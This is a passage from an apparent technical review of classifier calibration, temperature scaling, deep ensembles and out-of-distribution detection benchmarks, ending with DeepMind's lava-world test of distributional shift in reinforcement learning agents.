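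The CIFAR-10 calibration errors look more serious when compared with the error rates. An overconfident classifier's ECE can't exceed its error rate. LeNet's error rate was 15.6%, and its ECE was about a fifth of that. ResNet-110's error rate was only 6.2%, but its ECE was about three quarters of that, so it was nearly as overconfident as its accuracy allowed. Guo and colleagues used the same ratio to argue that their two datasets with an ECE below 1% were not real exceptions.

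The right comparison depends on how the confidence scores are used. Plain ECE suits someone who averages over all predictions. For someone who uses low confidence to find errors, it matters that the newer networks gave high confidence to most of their mistakes, even though they made fewer.

### The theory of temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling to calibrate a model. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the method to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same formula to test whether two-class probabilities were calibrated. Cox fitted the inverse temperature, 1/T, and checked whether it differed from 1. A value below 1 meant that the probabilities varied too much, as an overconfident network's do.

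Mattei and Loureiro's main new result explains part of the advantage over matrix scaling. They asked which corrections of the form Wz + b never change the predicted class, whatever the logits are. They proved that W and b must then have the form

W = β·I + 1·αᵀ and b = γ·1, with β > 0

The matrix I leaves the logits unchanged, so β·I multiplies all of them by β. The remaining terms add the same amount to every logit, which doesn't affect the softmax output, so only β matters, and it equals 1/T. Temperature scaling is therefore the only linear correction guaranteed to preserve accuracy. A more flexible correction with the same guarantee has to be nonlinear, such as a small network that sets a different temperature for each image.

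Matrix scaling can still work when it is carefully regularized. Mattei and Loureiro cite later studies in which regularized versions were competitive with temperature scaling, so the 25.5% reflects overfitting more than an inherent fault in the method.

A classifier's probabilities imply an average log loss, which is the loss it would have if those probabilities were correct. When the classifier is overconfident, its actual loss is larger than this. At the best temperature T, the two are equal on the labelled images.

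The correction fails if the classifier makes no errors on the labelled images, because the log loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, and every confidence goes to 100%. This can easily happen with a small sample. A classifier with 98% accuracy has a 36% chance of getting 50 images all right, and the correction would then make it as overconfident as possible. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a little regularization.

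A higher temperature makes the probabilities for any single image more even by most reasonable measures of uncertainty. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the rescaled one is the closest to the original in KL divergence. But this doesn't make temperature scaling the best possible correction. Mattei and Loureiro cite a 2025 proof that the ideal correction is usually nonlinear even in very simple cases, and they consider it an open question why scaling by a single number works so well.

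### Errors in the calibration error

The ECE also has problems. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) showed in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that the best-looking correction method can depend on the calibration measure used.

One flaw of the ECE is that errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin holds 50 predictions with 82% confidence, all of them right, and 50 with 98% confidence, of which 80% are right. Both groups are off by 18 percentage points, but the bin adds nothing to the ECE because its average confidence and accuracy are both 90%. Equal-width bins make this more likely, because modern networks give most predictions very high confidence, so one or two bins contain most of the test set. Nixon and colleagues recommend choosing bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions.

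The ECE also ignores every class except the predicted one. A doctor may care about the second most likely disease, and its probability could be badly wrong without affecting the ECE. Because the ECE combines all classes in the same bins, overconfidence about one class can cancel out underconfidence about another.

Nixon and colleagues applied histogram binning to an ImageNet network. The ordinary ECE fell from 6.7% to 1.5%, but the error calculated for each class separately fell only from 22.4% to 18.1%. A version of histogram binning that treats each class separately reduced this stricter measure further, to 15.6%, but raised the ordinary ECE to 8.3%.

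Histogram binning is an extreme case because it adjusts the quantity that the ECE measures. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) extended the criticism to temperature scaling and similar methods, which they found to be less calibrated than reported. Because these methods can give every input a different confidence, averaging within bins hides some of the remaining errors, and the binned figure underestimates the true calibration error by an unknown amount.

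"Verified Uncertainty Calibration" (2019) proposed fitting a scaling function and then rounding its outputs to one fixed value per bin. With so few possible values, engineers can measure the calibration error properly. With 100 bins, the method's error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning on CIFAR-10 and five times lower on ImageNet. The paper also used an estimator from meteorology that corrects for the effect of small samples.

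Small samples have the opposite effect and raise the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence, its measured accuracy will typically differ from 80% by about three points by chance. The ECE uses absolute values, so these differences add up across bins instead of cancelling. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) showed that this bias is smaller for more accurate networks, which can distort comparisons. In one family of ResNets, the more accurate networks had a better or worse ECE depending only on the number of bins.

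These biases are far too small to explain an ECE of 16.5% on 10,000 test images, but they matter more for the results after correction. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated classifier with the ResNet-110's accuracy would still score about 1% on CIFAR-100 with 15 bins. The 1.3% ECE after temperature scaling is therefore close to the lowest value the test could show, and small differences between the better correction methods mean little.

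A model can also have a low ECE without making useful predictions. Clarté and colleagues note that a predictor has an ECE of zero if it gives every image the same probabilities, equal to how common each class is. They therefore also reported the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, which penalises uninformative predictions as well as miscalibrated ones. Guo and colleagues also reported the log loss, which temperature scaling lowered in all their tests.

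### Newer architectures

Guo and colleagues observed that miscalibration worsens even as classification error falls, and many readers took this as a trend that would continue. Minderer and colleagues, at Google, tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found no such general trend.

On ImageNet, several recent families of networks were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. They included the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, which lack a ResNet's convolutions, and BiT, a ResNet pretrained on a very large collection of images. The vision transformer and MLP-Mixer were still better calibrated than older networks after temperature scaling, so the difference was not only in average confidence. After temperature scaling, BiT was about as well calibrated as the ResNets of 2017.

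Within most families, larger networks had a slightly higher ECE, as Guo and colleagues had found. But they also made fewer errors, and size could not explain the differences between families. At a given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT. In ResNeXt-WSL, a family trained on social media images and their hashtags, larger networks had both a lower ECE and fewer errors. On images that were artificially blurred or otherwise damaged, larger networks instead tended to be better calibrated.

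The amount of training data didn't explain the differences either. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest network's ECE was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively. Longer training made networks more accurate but somewhat worse calibrated, which is consistent with the log-loss explanation.

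Minderer and colleagues suggested, by elimination, that architecture is an important factor, and possibly the absence of convolutions. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the architecture, because the model families also differ in their training recipes. But it does show that networks can become more accurate without the worsening in calibration reported in 2017.

Smaller convolutional networks also gave mixed results in the 2023 tests by Clarté and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, a VGG19 with an error rate of 26.4% had an ECE of 19.9%, while a RepVGG with an error rate of 22.5% had an ECE of 5.3%. Depth still made a difference between two otherwise similar ResNets, with an ECE of 10.2% for the 20-layer network and 14% for the 56-layer one.

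Minderer and colleagues also questioned how much the remaining differences in calibration matter. They compared two BiT networks in a setting where the system can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The larger network had an error rate 8 percentage points lower but an ECE about one point higher. It incurred a lower overall penalty unless the system declined more than 70% of the inputs. The more accurate of two such networks is usually the better choice, although a different balance of penalties could change that.

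### Calibration of language models

A language model can express confidence through its softmax probabilities or by stating a number in words. Plaut and colleagues found that the softmax probabilities were too high but useful for ranking answers. According to a 2025 study that Mattei and Loureiro cite, language models are somewhat well calibrated after initial training on text, both for the next word and for answers to questions. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning tends to damage this calibration, as does reasoning step by step before answering. Researchers have fitted temperatures to labelled answers to repair it, much as Guo and colleagues did for images.

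The confidence a model states in words is often less informative than its softmax probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The entropy of their softmax probabilities separates right from wrong answers substantially better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates from a model's internal activity how likely its answer is to be right, then alters that activity so that the stated confidence matches the estimate. This made calibration error much lower in every model tested.

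The problem persists in larger models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier language models to state their confidence and graded the responses with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. On a simple right-or-wrong version of the score, where lower is better, a model that is right 70% of the time but always claims to be certain would score 0.30, while stating 50% every time would score 0.25.

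How a model ranks problems by its stated probability of success can still be informative when the problems are very hard. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and state its probability of proving or disproving each one, which had to be at least 50%. They dropped 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The stated probabilities had an AUROC of 71%, so a conjecture that the model resolved usually had a higher probability than one that it did not.

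## Deep ensembles and the test of confidence under shift

Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by the same number for every input, familiar or not. Averaging the probabilities of several networks can lower confidence more selectively, because it has the largest effect where the networks disagree. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed this as a way to measure uncertainty. The three DeepMind researchers released the paper in December 2016, two months after the MSP baseline, and it appeared at NeurIPS a year later.

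### Training several networks and averaging them

The method takes three steps, plus an optional one.

1. Train M networks of the same design, usually five, on the full training set. Each starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different random order.
2. Use a proper scoring rule as the training loss.
3. Optionally, train each network on adversarial examples as well.
4. For a new input, average the networks' probabilities: p(y|x) = (1/M) · Σ pₘ(y|x).

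Suppose one network gives a photograph a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, while another gives the reverse. Averaging their predictions gives 50% for each animal, so the ensemble's confidence is 50%, while each network's is 90%. If both networks had given "cat" 90%, the average would still be 90%. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, and its accuracy is usually a little higher than theirs. Averaging therefore reduces overconfidence, but it can also make an ensemble of well-calibrated networks underconfident.

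A scoring rule grades stated probabilities against what actually happens. If S(p, q) is the expected score for stating p when the true probabilities are q, and higher is better, the rule is proper when

S(p, q) ≤ S(q, q), with equality only if p = q

Under a proper scoring rule, the best strategy is to state the true probabilities. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under the log loss, where lower is better, stating 70% has an expected loss of 0.61, stating 90% has 0.76 and stating 99% has 1.39. A rule whose score was the probability given to the correct answer, with higher being better, would not be proper, because stating 70% would score 0.58 on average and stating 100% would score 0.70.

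The cross-entropy loss is a proper scoring rule, so ordinary classifiers already meet this condition. This does not guarantee calibration, because a proper scoring rule is defined by its average over the true distribution, while a network trains on a finite sample. Guo and colleagues had trained their overconfident networks with this loss. The condition matters more when networks predict a quantity instead of a class. In one test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks to minimise squared error, which does not measure uncertainty. Intervals based on the spread of the networks' predictions should have contained 80% of the outcomes but contained only 20%.

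Bagging, an older way to make the members of an ensemble differ, trains each one on a random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and bagging made the results worse here. Random starting weights and shuffling the data made the members differ enough without it.

The optional adversarial training moves each pixel by 1% of its range in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on the altered image with its original label. ODIN changes its inputs in the opposite direction. Adversarial training improved results on MNIST, but on images of house numbers its benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

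### Monte Carlo dropout, the main rival

Monte Carlo dropout, which Geifman and El-Yaniv compared with the MSP, adapts dropout, a training technique that limits overfitting. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on and averaged the outputs of many passes.

Gal and Ghahramani justified their use of dropout with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its possible weights instead of one fixed set, and it predicts by averaging over that distribution. Calculating the average exactly takes too much computation, but they showed that training with dropout approximates it for a particular statistical model, the deep Gaussian process.

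They illustrated the method with twelve pictures of the digit 1, each rotated a little further than the last. The network labelled the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the pictures it labelled 5, the softmax outputs varied greatly over 100 passes, which would be a good reason to ask a person for the label.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted the Bayesian interpretation of dropout because a sensible approximation to the Bayesian average has to depend on the training data, and engineers often fix the dropout rate without looking at the data. They found it more plausible to see dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights, which led them to try an ensemble of separate networks. Five separate networks take five times the training and storage of one. At test time, both methods need several passes per input.

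### Tests on unknown classes

On the full ImageNet task, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The log loss fell from 0.96 to 0.81 with five and 0.79 with ten. Five networks gave almost nine tenths of the improvement that ten gave. The ensembles were not compared with dropout on ImageNet because that would have required too much computation.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested networks on unknown classes by training them on MNIST digits and showing them notMNIST letters. They measured the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which can be at most 2.3 with ten classes. Entropy on the letters rose much faster with more networks than with more dropout passes. Monte Carlo dropout still gave some letters an entropy near zero, meaning it assigned almost all the probability to one digit. The ensemble's members agreed most about the letter I,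 which looks like a 1.

Networks trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs gave a similar result. In a third test, networks trained only on the dog breeds in ImageNet also became more uncertain about pictures of other things as the size of the ensemble increased.

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" then mixed digits with letters, kept only the predictions above a chosen confidence, and plotted their accuracy against that threshold. Every letter counts as an error because the networks can only predict digits. Accuracy stayed low with Monte Carlo dropout, even at high thresholds, but was much higher with the ensembles.

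Unlike an AUROC, this curve depends on the confidence values themselves, not only on their ranking. A network that gives every digit a confidence of 99% and every letter 95% has an AUROC of 100%, because every digit ranks above every letter. But a user who accepts answers above 90% would accept all the letters, and with equal numbers of letters and digits, at most half of the accepted answers could be right. The curve also depends on the share of letters in the mixture, and it counts a misread digit and an accepted letter as equally bad.

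The paper gives these results only as histograms and curves, with no AUROC, so we can't tell whether an ensemble would have beaten the 85% that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported for the plain MSP on digits against notMNIST letters.

### Calibration on corrupted images

Researchers can measure calibration directly on blurred photographs of familiar objects, because the photographs still have correct labels. They can't check confidence against accuracy on letters, because none of the classifier's possible answers is right. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured calibration on such shifted data on a large scale. Most of the team worked at Google, and Lakshminarayanan was on it, so this was not a fully independent test of ensembles.

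The study applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images at five levels of severity, giving 80 damaged versions of each test set. It compared a single network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, and several approximate Bayesian methods, including stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a distribution for each weight.

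The table shows the ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) in percent. Each method has 80 ECE values per dataset, one for each damaged test set. A quarter of them lie below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper quartile.

| Data | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
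| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVI | 2.9 | 6.4 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | Single network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet | Monte Carlo dropout | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the damage increased. On the easier test sets, the ensemble had no advantage over dropout, and on CIFAR-10 it was slightly worse than temperature scaling. It did have an advantage on the harder sets. On ImageNet, its upper quartile was less than half that of dropout or temperature scaling.

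Temperature scaling did better than no correction on damaged images, but it helped much less than on clean ones. An engineer fits the temperature to clean labelled images and then keeps it fixed. Damage usually lowers a network's accuracy more than its confidence, so the right temperature rises with the damage.

In the earlier two-class example, the classifier was 99% confident and 90% accurate on clean images, and a temperature of 2.1 lowered its confidence to 90%. Suppose heavy blur reduces its accuracy to 60%, while the gap between its logits shrinks only from 4.6 to 3.6. Its uncorrected confidence is then 97%. Dividing the logits by 2.1 lowers this to 85%, which is still 25 points too high. A temperature of about 9 would bring confidence down to 60%, but finding that value requires labelled blurred images.

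Unlike a fixed correction of this kind, averaging an ensemble's predictions lowers confidence more as the damage to the images gets worse, because members trained on the same clean images often make different mistakes on damaged ones. Averaging helps less when the members make the same mistake.

Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a user would click on an online advertisement, and simulated shift by randomly replacing some of the category labels in the data. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 9.7% for a single network to 11.3%. The ensemble's median ECE was 10.0%, also higher than the single network's, though the ensemble had the best Brier score for most amounts of shift. Dropout had the lowest median ECE, 8.5%.

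On MNIST, SVI had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but did best on rotated and shifted ones. On larger datasets it was hard to train at all. The ranking of methods on MNIST didn't predict their ranking elsewhere, which is a reason for caution about the digit tests in the original ensemble paper.

Unfamiliar classes remained difficult even for ensembles. In one test, networks learned to recognise 10 kinds of bacteria from DNA sequences and were then tested on a mixture that included sequences from 60 other kinds. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with at least 90% confidence were right.

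### Whether one larger network would do as well

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network, so Ovadia and colleagues tested whether size alone explained its better calibration. They doubled the number of filters in their single CIFAR-10 networks and found that the wider networks were no better calibrated under medium or heavy damage. They concluded that size was not the whole explanation.

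Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on ordinary images. They first examined the popular explanation that ensembles are useful because their members disagree more on unfamiliar data. For this they split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

U(average prediction) = disagreement + average of U(each member's prediction)

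Here U = 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is zero when a prediction is completely certain. Disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. In the cat and dog example, each network has U = 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. The average prediction has U = 0.5, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.32.

Ensembles disagree more on shifted images than on ordinary ones because each member is less certain about them. Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, and found that at a given level of individual uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same on ordinary and shifted images. Disagreement therefore gave little sign of unfamiliar data beyond the members' own uncertainty.

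They next compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, a WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs of the same classes. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as between two ensembles or two single networks of equal performance.

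Finally, they plotted performance on shifted images against performance on ordinary ones for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. Single networks followed a regular trend, so their performance on shifted images could be predicted from their performance on ordinary ones. Ensembles followed the same trend in accuracy, log loss and Brier score. They did better than their own members on shifted images, but no better than a single network that performed equally well on ordinary ones would.

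The comparison is less direct for calibration. A network's ECE on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted ones, so there was no trend to compare ensembles with. Abe and colleagues instead used a related measure based on squared gaps, and ensembles again had no special advantage on it.

The papers by Ovadia's group and Abe's group disagree less than they seem to. Ovadia's group doubled the width of a network and still didn't match the ensemble's performance. Guo and colleagues had already found that extra width can make a network more overconfident. Abe's group chose a larger network that did match the ensemble, which shows that some single networks can do so but not that every larger network will. Minderer and colleagues found that larger networks were often better calibrated on damaged images, which gives some support to Abe's group.

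All the shifted images in Abe and colleagues' experiments showed familiar classes, so the results provide little evidence about the letters and DNA sequences in the other tests. They also accepted that ensembling reliably improves a network, and that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

Some theory supports their view. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) analyses random-feature models, which predict a number using fixed random features and train only the final layer. If each model has more features than training examples, averaging infinitely many of them gives exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The theorem does not cover an ensemble of five classifiers that learn their features, but it makes the similarity less surprising.

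### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Ensembles still beat single networks of the same size in recent tests. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with the most severe level of damage. The ECE was 32.3% for one network and 20.6% for an ensemble. Accuracy rose only from 55.8% to 57.5%, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence. The ensemble's confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of about 21 points, which is enough to mislead a user badly.

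A review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), calls deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" for measuring uncertainty, but says their apparent advantage narrows once the individual networks are calibrated. This fits the arithmetic, since averaging the networks' predictions helps most when the networks are overconfident.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, replaced artificial damage with changes that happen in practice, such as a new hospital scanner, a different staining method for tissue slides or cameras in another location. They trained 420 networks for eight tasks and formed ensembles of three. With every correction they tried, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than individual networks.

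Roschewitz and colleagues got better calibration on shifted images by fitting a temperature to each network before averaging, but fitting one temperature to the finished ensemble was often better on familiar images. A likely reason is that averaging calibrated networks leaves the ensemble slightly underconfident on familiar images, which helps when accuracy drops. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes this underconfidence.

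They also found a partial remedy for single networks. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for fitting the temperature, with about one texture for every ten familiar images. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, but sometimes worsened it on familiar images. With ensembles, the same addition often made calibration worse.

Other methods can beat ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) introduced MoDEX, a single network designed to estimate its own uncertainty, and compared it with an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10. The ensemble was slightly more accurate, at 92.55% against 92.46%. MoDEX scored 91.6 to the ensemble's 84.8 at detecting images of house numbers, but the two were almost equal on CIFAR-100 images. MoDEX's developers made this comparison themselves. In *On Local Posterior Structure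 in Deep Ensembles* (2025), Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues found that ensembles of Bayesian networks did better than ordinary ensembles on out-of-distribution measures, but that ordinary ensembles did better on familiar data when they were large enough.

None of these experiments repeats Abe's comparison with a larger ordinary network of equal performance, so they don't settle whether ensembles are necessary. Roschewitz's group also found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very large datasets, were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. After a further test, they attributed this to the pretraining rather than the size of the networks.

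Fine-tuning makes ensembles harder to build, however. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) describes ensembles of large pretrained models as often impractical, because training and running several takes a lot of compute. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model also tend to reach similar solutions, so averaging them changes little. Roschewitz's group got its best results overall from ensembles of fine-tuned classifiers, but drew the members from a pool built on four or five different foundation models.

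## How distributional shift became a benchmark, and what the benchmark left out

The early detectors, the calibration work and the deep ensembles all bear on the problem that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called distributional shift, but the researchers tested different things and gave different reasons for their tests.

| Work | Where | What counted as shift | Outliers seen before the test | Main measures | Stated motive |
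|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP baseline, Hendrycks and Gimpel | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Other datasets, held-out topics, noise | None for the MSP | AUROC, AUPR | Confident errors that give no warning |
| Deep ensembles, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | DeepMind | Other datasets, unknown classes | None | Entropy, accuracy above a confidence threshold | Harm from confident wrong predictions |
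| ODIN, Liang and colleagues | University of Illinois, Facebook | Other image datasets, held-out classes, noise | 1,000 images per outlier set, for tuning | FPR95, AUROC | Little control over the inputs in use |
| Calibration, Guo and colleagues | Cornell University | None | None | ECE | Self-driving cars and medicine |
| Generated outliers, Lee and colleagues | KAIST (South Korea), University of Michigan, Google Brain | Other image datasets | Generated images in training, 1,000 real ones per set for tuning | FPR95, AUROC | Overconfident networks in real applications |
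| Confidence branch, DeVries and Taylor | University of Guelph | Other image datasets | Some, to set the size of the input change | FPR95, AUROC | Networks that miss their own errors |

Hendrycks and Gimpel cited "Concrete Problems" twice in their opening paragraph and wrote that estimating when a model is in error "is of great concern to AI Safety". They also worried that unflagged misdiagnoses could slow the adoption of machine learning in medicine. Liang and colleagues cited "Concrete Problems" for the point that classifiers should detect their own uncertainty about new kinds of input.

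Guo and colleagues did not cite it, and used examples from self-driving cars and medicine instead. Their argument holds even without distributional shift, because a network can be overconfident about patients exactly like those in its training data.

### From a changed world to a second dataset

Amodei and colleagues illustrated distributional shift with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. What it learned in offices might be dangerous on a factory floor, and they asked how to ensure that the robot "recognizes, and behaves robustly" in the new environment. Testing this directly would require running a robot in both an office and a factory, while the 2016 baseline needed only a trained classifier and two sets of inputs.

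Using a second dataset to represent a changed world made testing easy. The examples in that dataset need no labels, because all of them count as out-of-distribution, and other laboratories can use the same files. The main results table in the ODIN paper contains 28 comparisons.

But this leaves only two kinds of input, in-distribution and out-of-distribution. If a camera lens slowly gets dirty, the shift doesn't begin at any particular image. The five levels of image corruption in Ovadia and colleagues' tests capture some of this gradual change, although each level is a fixed test set and not a change over time.

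Some shifts don't show up in any single image. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained when the disease was rare and used after it has become common. Suppose 1% of the patients in the training data had pneumonia, and the classifier correctly gave a certain scan a 10% chance of showing it. If 20% of patients now have pneumonia, and the scans of sick and healthy people look the same as before, the odds for that scan are about 25 times higher. The correct probability is now 73%, but the classifier still reports 10%. A detector that examines images one at a time can't catch this error, because the scan is ordinary.

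In another of their examples, nearly all the waterbirds in the training photographs have water behind them, and the classifier learns to rely on the background. It may then mislabel a waterbird standing on land, although both waterbirds and land backgrounds appear in the training set.

Liu and colleagues distinguish six causes of shift, and the usual OOD test corresponds most closely to just one of them, open-set label shift. Some class y never occurs in the training source but does occur in use:

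P(y | training) = 0 and P(y | use) > 0

The known classes must look the same as before.

In the benchmarks, a detector recognises a new environment if it gives inputs from that environment lower scores than familiar inputs. Researchers can then use the AUROC to compare detectors without agreeing on a threshold. But the detector scores each input alone, and the score doesn't affect the next input. A cleaning robot's moves determine what it sees next, so an early mistake can take it further from familiar surroundings.

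Amodei and colleagues thought systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech recognisers, usually have limited potential to cause harm, while people may be unable to correct the harm done by a system that controls machinery. The benchmarks therefore developed around the less dangerous kind of system, although a classifier can also be part of a machine that acts.

Finally, the benchmark reduced safe behaviour to flagging inputs whose scores cross a threshold. FPR95 makes detectors easy to compare because it sets that threshold by the same rule for all of them, but none of the tests in the table covers what happens after an input is flagged. A flagged scan can wait for a doctor, whereas a car that flags the road ahead still has to act, and braking hard may be the wrong choice.

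### False alarms when outliers are rare

A flag is also less likely to be correct when outliers are rare. Suppose the two detectors compared in the ODIN paper's abstract receive 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD. The table also includes a perfect detector, which ranks every outlier below every normal input.

| Detector | FPR95 | Outliers caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
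|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 34.7% | 65 | 495 | 12% |
| ODIN | 4.3% | 96 | 495 | 16% |
| Perfect ranking | 0% | 100 | 495 | 17% |

ODIN catches almost all the outliers, but only about one in six of its alarms is real. FPR95 uses a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs, so all three detectors wrongly flag the other 5%, or 495 out of 9,900. Even a detector that caught every outlier would raise mostly false alarms at this threshold. For half its alarms to be real, a detector would have to flag no more than about 1% of normal inputs. FPR95 doesn't show how many outliers ODIN would catch at that stricter threshold.

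Whether one real alarm in six is good enough depends on how much time and effort each check takes. A hospital might be willing to review 591 scans out of 10,000 to find 96 that its classifier was not built for, but a delivery robot that stopped for help at every alarm would make 495 unnecessary stops.

Liang and colleagues also reported a detection error, which does include a base rate:

detection error = ½ · (share of normal inputs flagged) + ½ · (share of outliers accepted)

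The original measure weights the rates of missed outliers and false alarms equally, which amounts to assuming that half of all inputs are outliers. On this measure, ODIN reduced the error from the MSP's 19.9% to 4.7%. If only 1% of inputs were outliers, the MSP would misjudge 5.3% of all inputs and ODIN 5.0%, so most of the improvement would disappear. This comparison understates ODIN's advantage, since missing an outlier may be far worse than raising a false alarm, but the equal weights are just as arbitrary.

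Hendrycks and Gimpel reported the AUPR because of this problem, but the share of outliers in their tests depended on the sizes of the datasets, not on an estimate of how often a classifier would encounter outliers in use. The share ranged from 48% to 80% for images and was as low as 4.5% for text.

These shares strongly affected the results. For CIFAR-100 against photographs of scenes, where outliers made up 73% of the inputs, the AUROC was 91% and the AUPR for detecting outliers was 96%. For a classifier of news stories on six subjects, with stories on two other subjects as outliers, the AUROC was about the same, at 92%, but only 4.5% of the stories were outliers and the AUPR was 56%.

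In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) asked for detectors that catch most anomalies while raising few false alarms, to prevent alarm fatigue, in which operators stop responding to alarms because most are false. They expected that organisations like those that run nuclear power plants and air traffic control might one day operate powerful machine learning systems. Such organisations also need possible explanations of how an anomaly arose. A maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 60% shows neither where an anomaly came from nor whether it is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that detectors could help locate an anomaly's origin, and that other work could help sort harmless anomalies from dangerous ones.

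### A test of behaviour instead of detection

In November 2017, the same month as Lee and colleagues' paper on generated outliers, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind published a very different test of distributional shift. *AI Safety Gridworlds* presents a set of small environments for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Each environment is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. It usually gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

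One of the environments, the lava world, tests distributional shift. The agent has to cross a bridge over a lake of lava to reach the goal. It trains on a single map, but in the test the bridge is randomly moved one cell up or down. Leike and colleagues did not train the agent on many versions of the map, because the test map would then hardly have been new to it.

They described two strategies that could work. The agent could observe where the lava is and steer around it, or it could plan a cautious path in advance, such as the one that stays farthest from the lava on the training map. The cautious path also offers some protection against changes that happen between observations.

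They tested two recent algorithms, Rainbow and A2C. They trained each agent in 20 runs of a million steps each and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. On the changed map, Rainbow scored −72.5 on average and A2C scored −78.5. An agent that reached the goal in ten steps would score 40. The agents sometimes ran straight into the lava and sometimes bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

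Leike and colleagues noted that deep networks with better uncertainty estimates might help such agents, but they did not test this. An agent would get no credit for merely noticing the change. If it recognised that the bridge had moved and spent the episode safely pushing against a wall, it would score −100, which is worse than the average of the agents that behaved erratically. Its four possible actions do not include asking a person for help. Leike and colleagues accepted that an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches its objective unsafely, because they wanted the score to reflect performance on the task as well as safety.

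The OOD benchmarks test whether a system recognises a new environment, and the lava world tests whether an agent behaves well in one. Neither tests whether an agent can notice a change and become more careful as a result, which is closer to what Amodei and colleagues had asked for.

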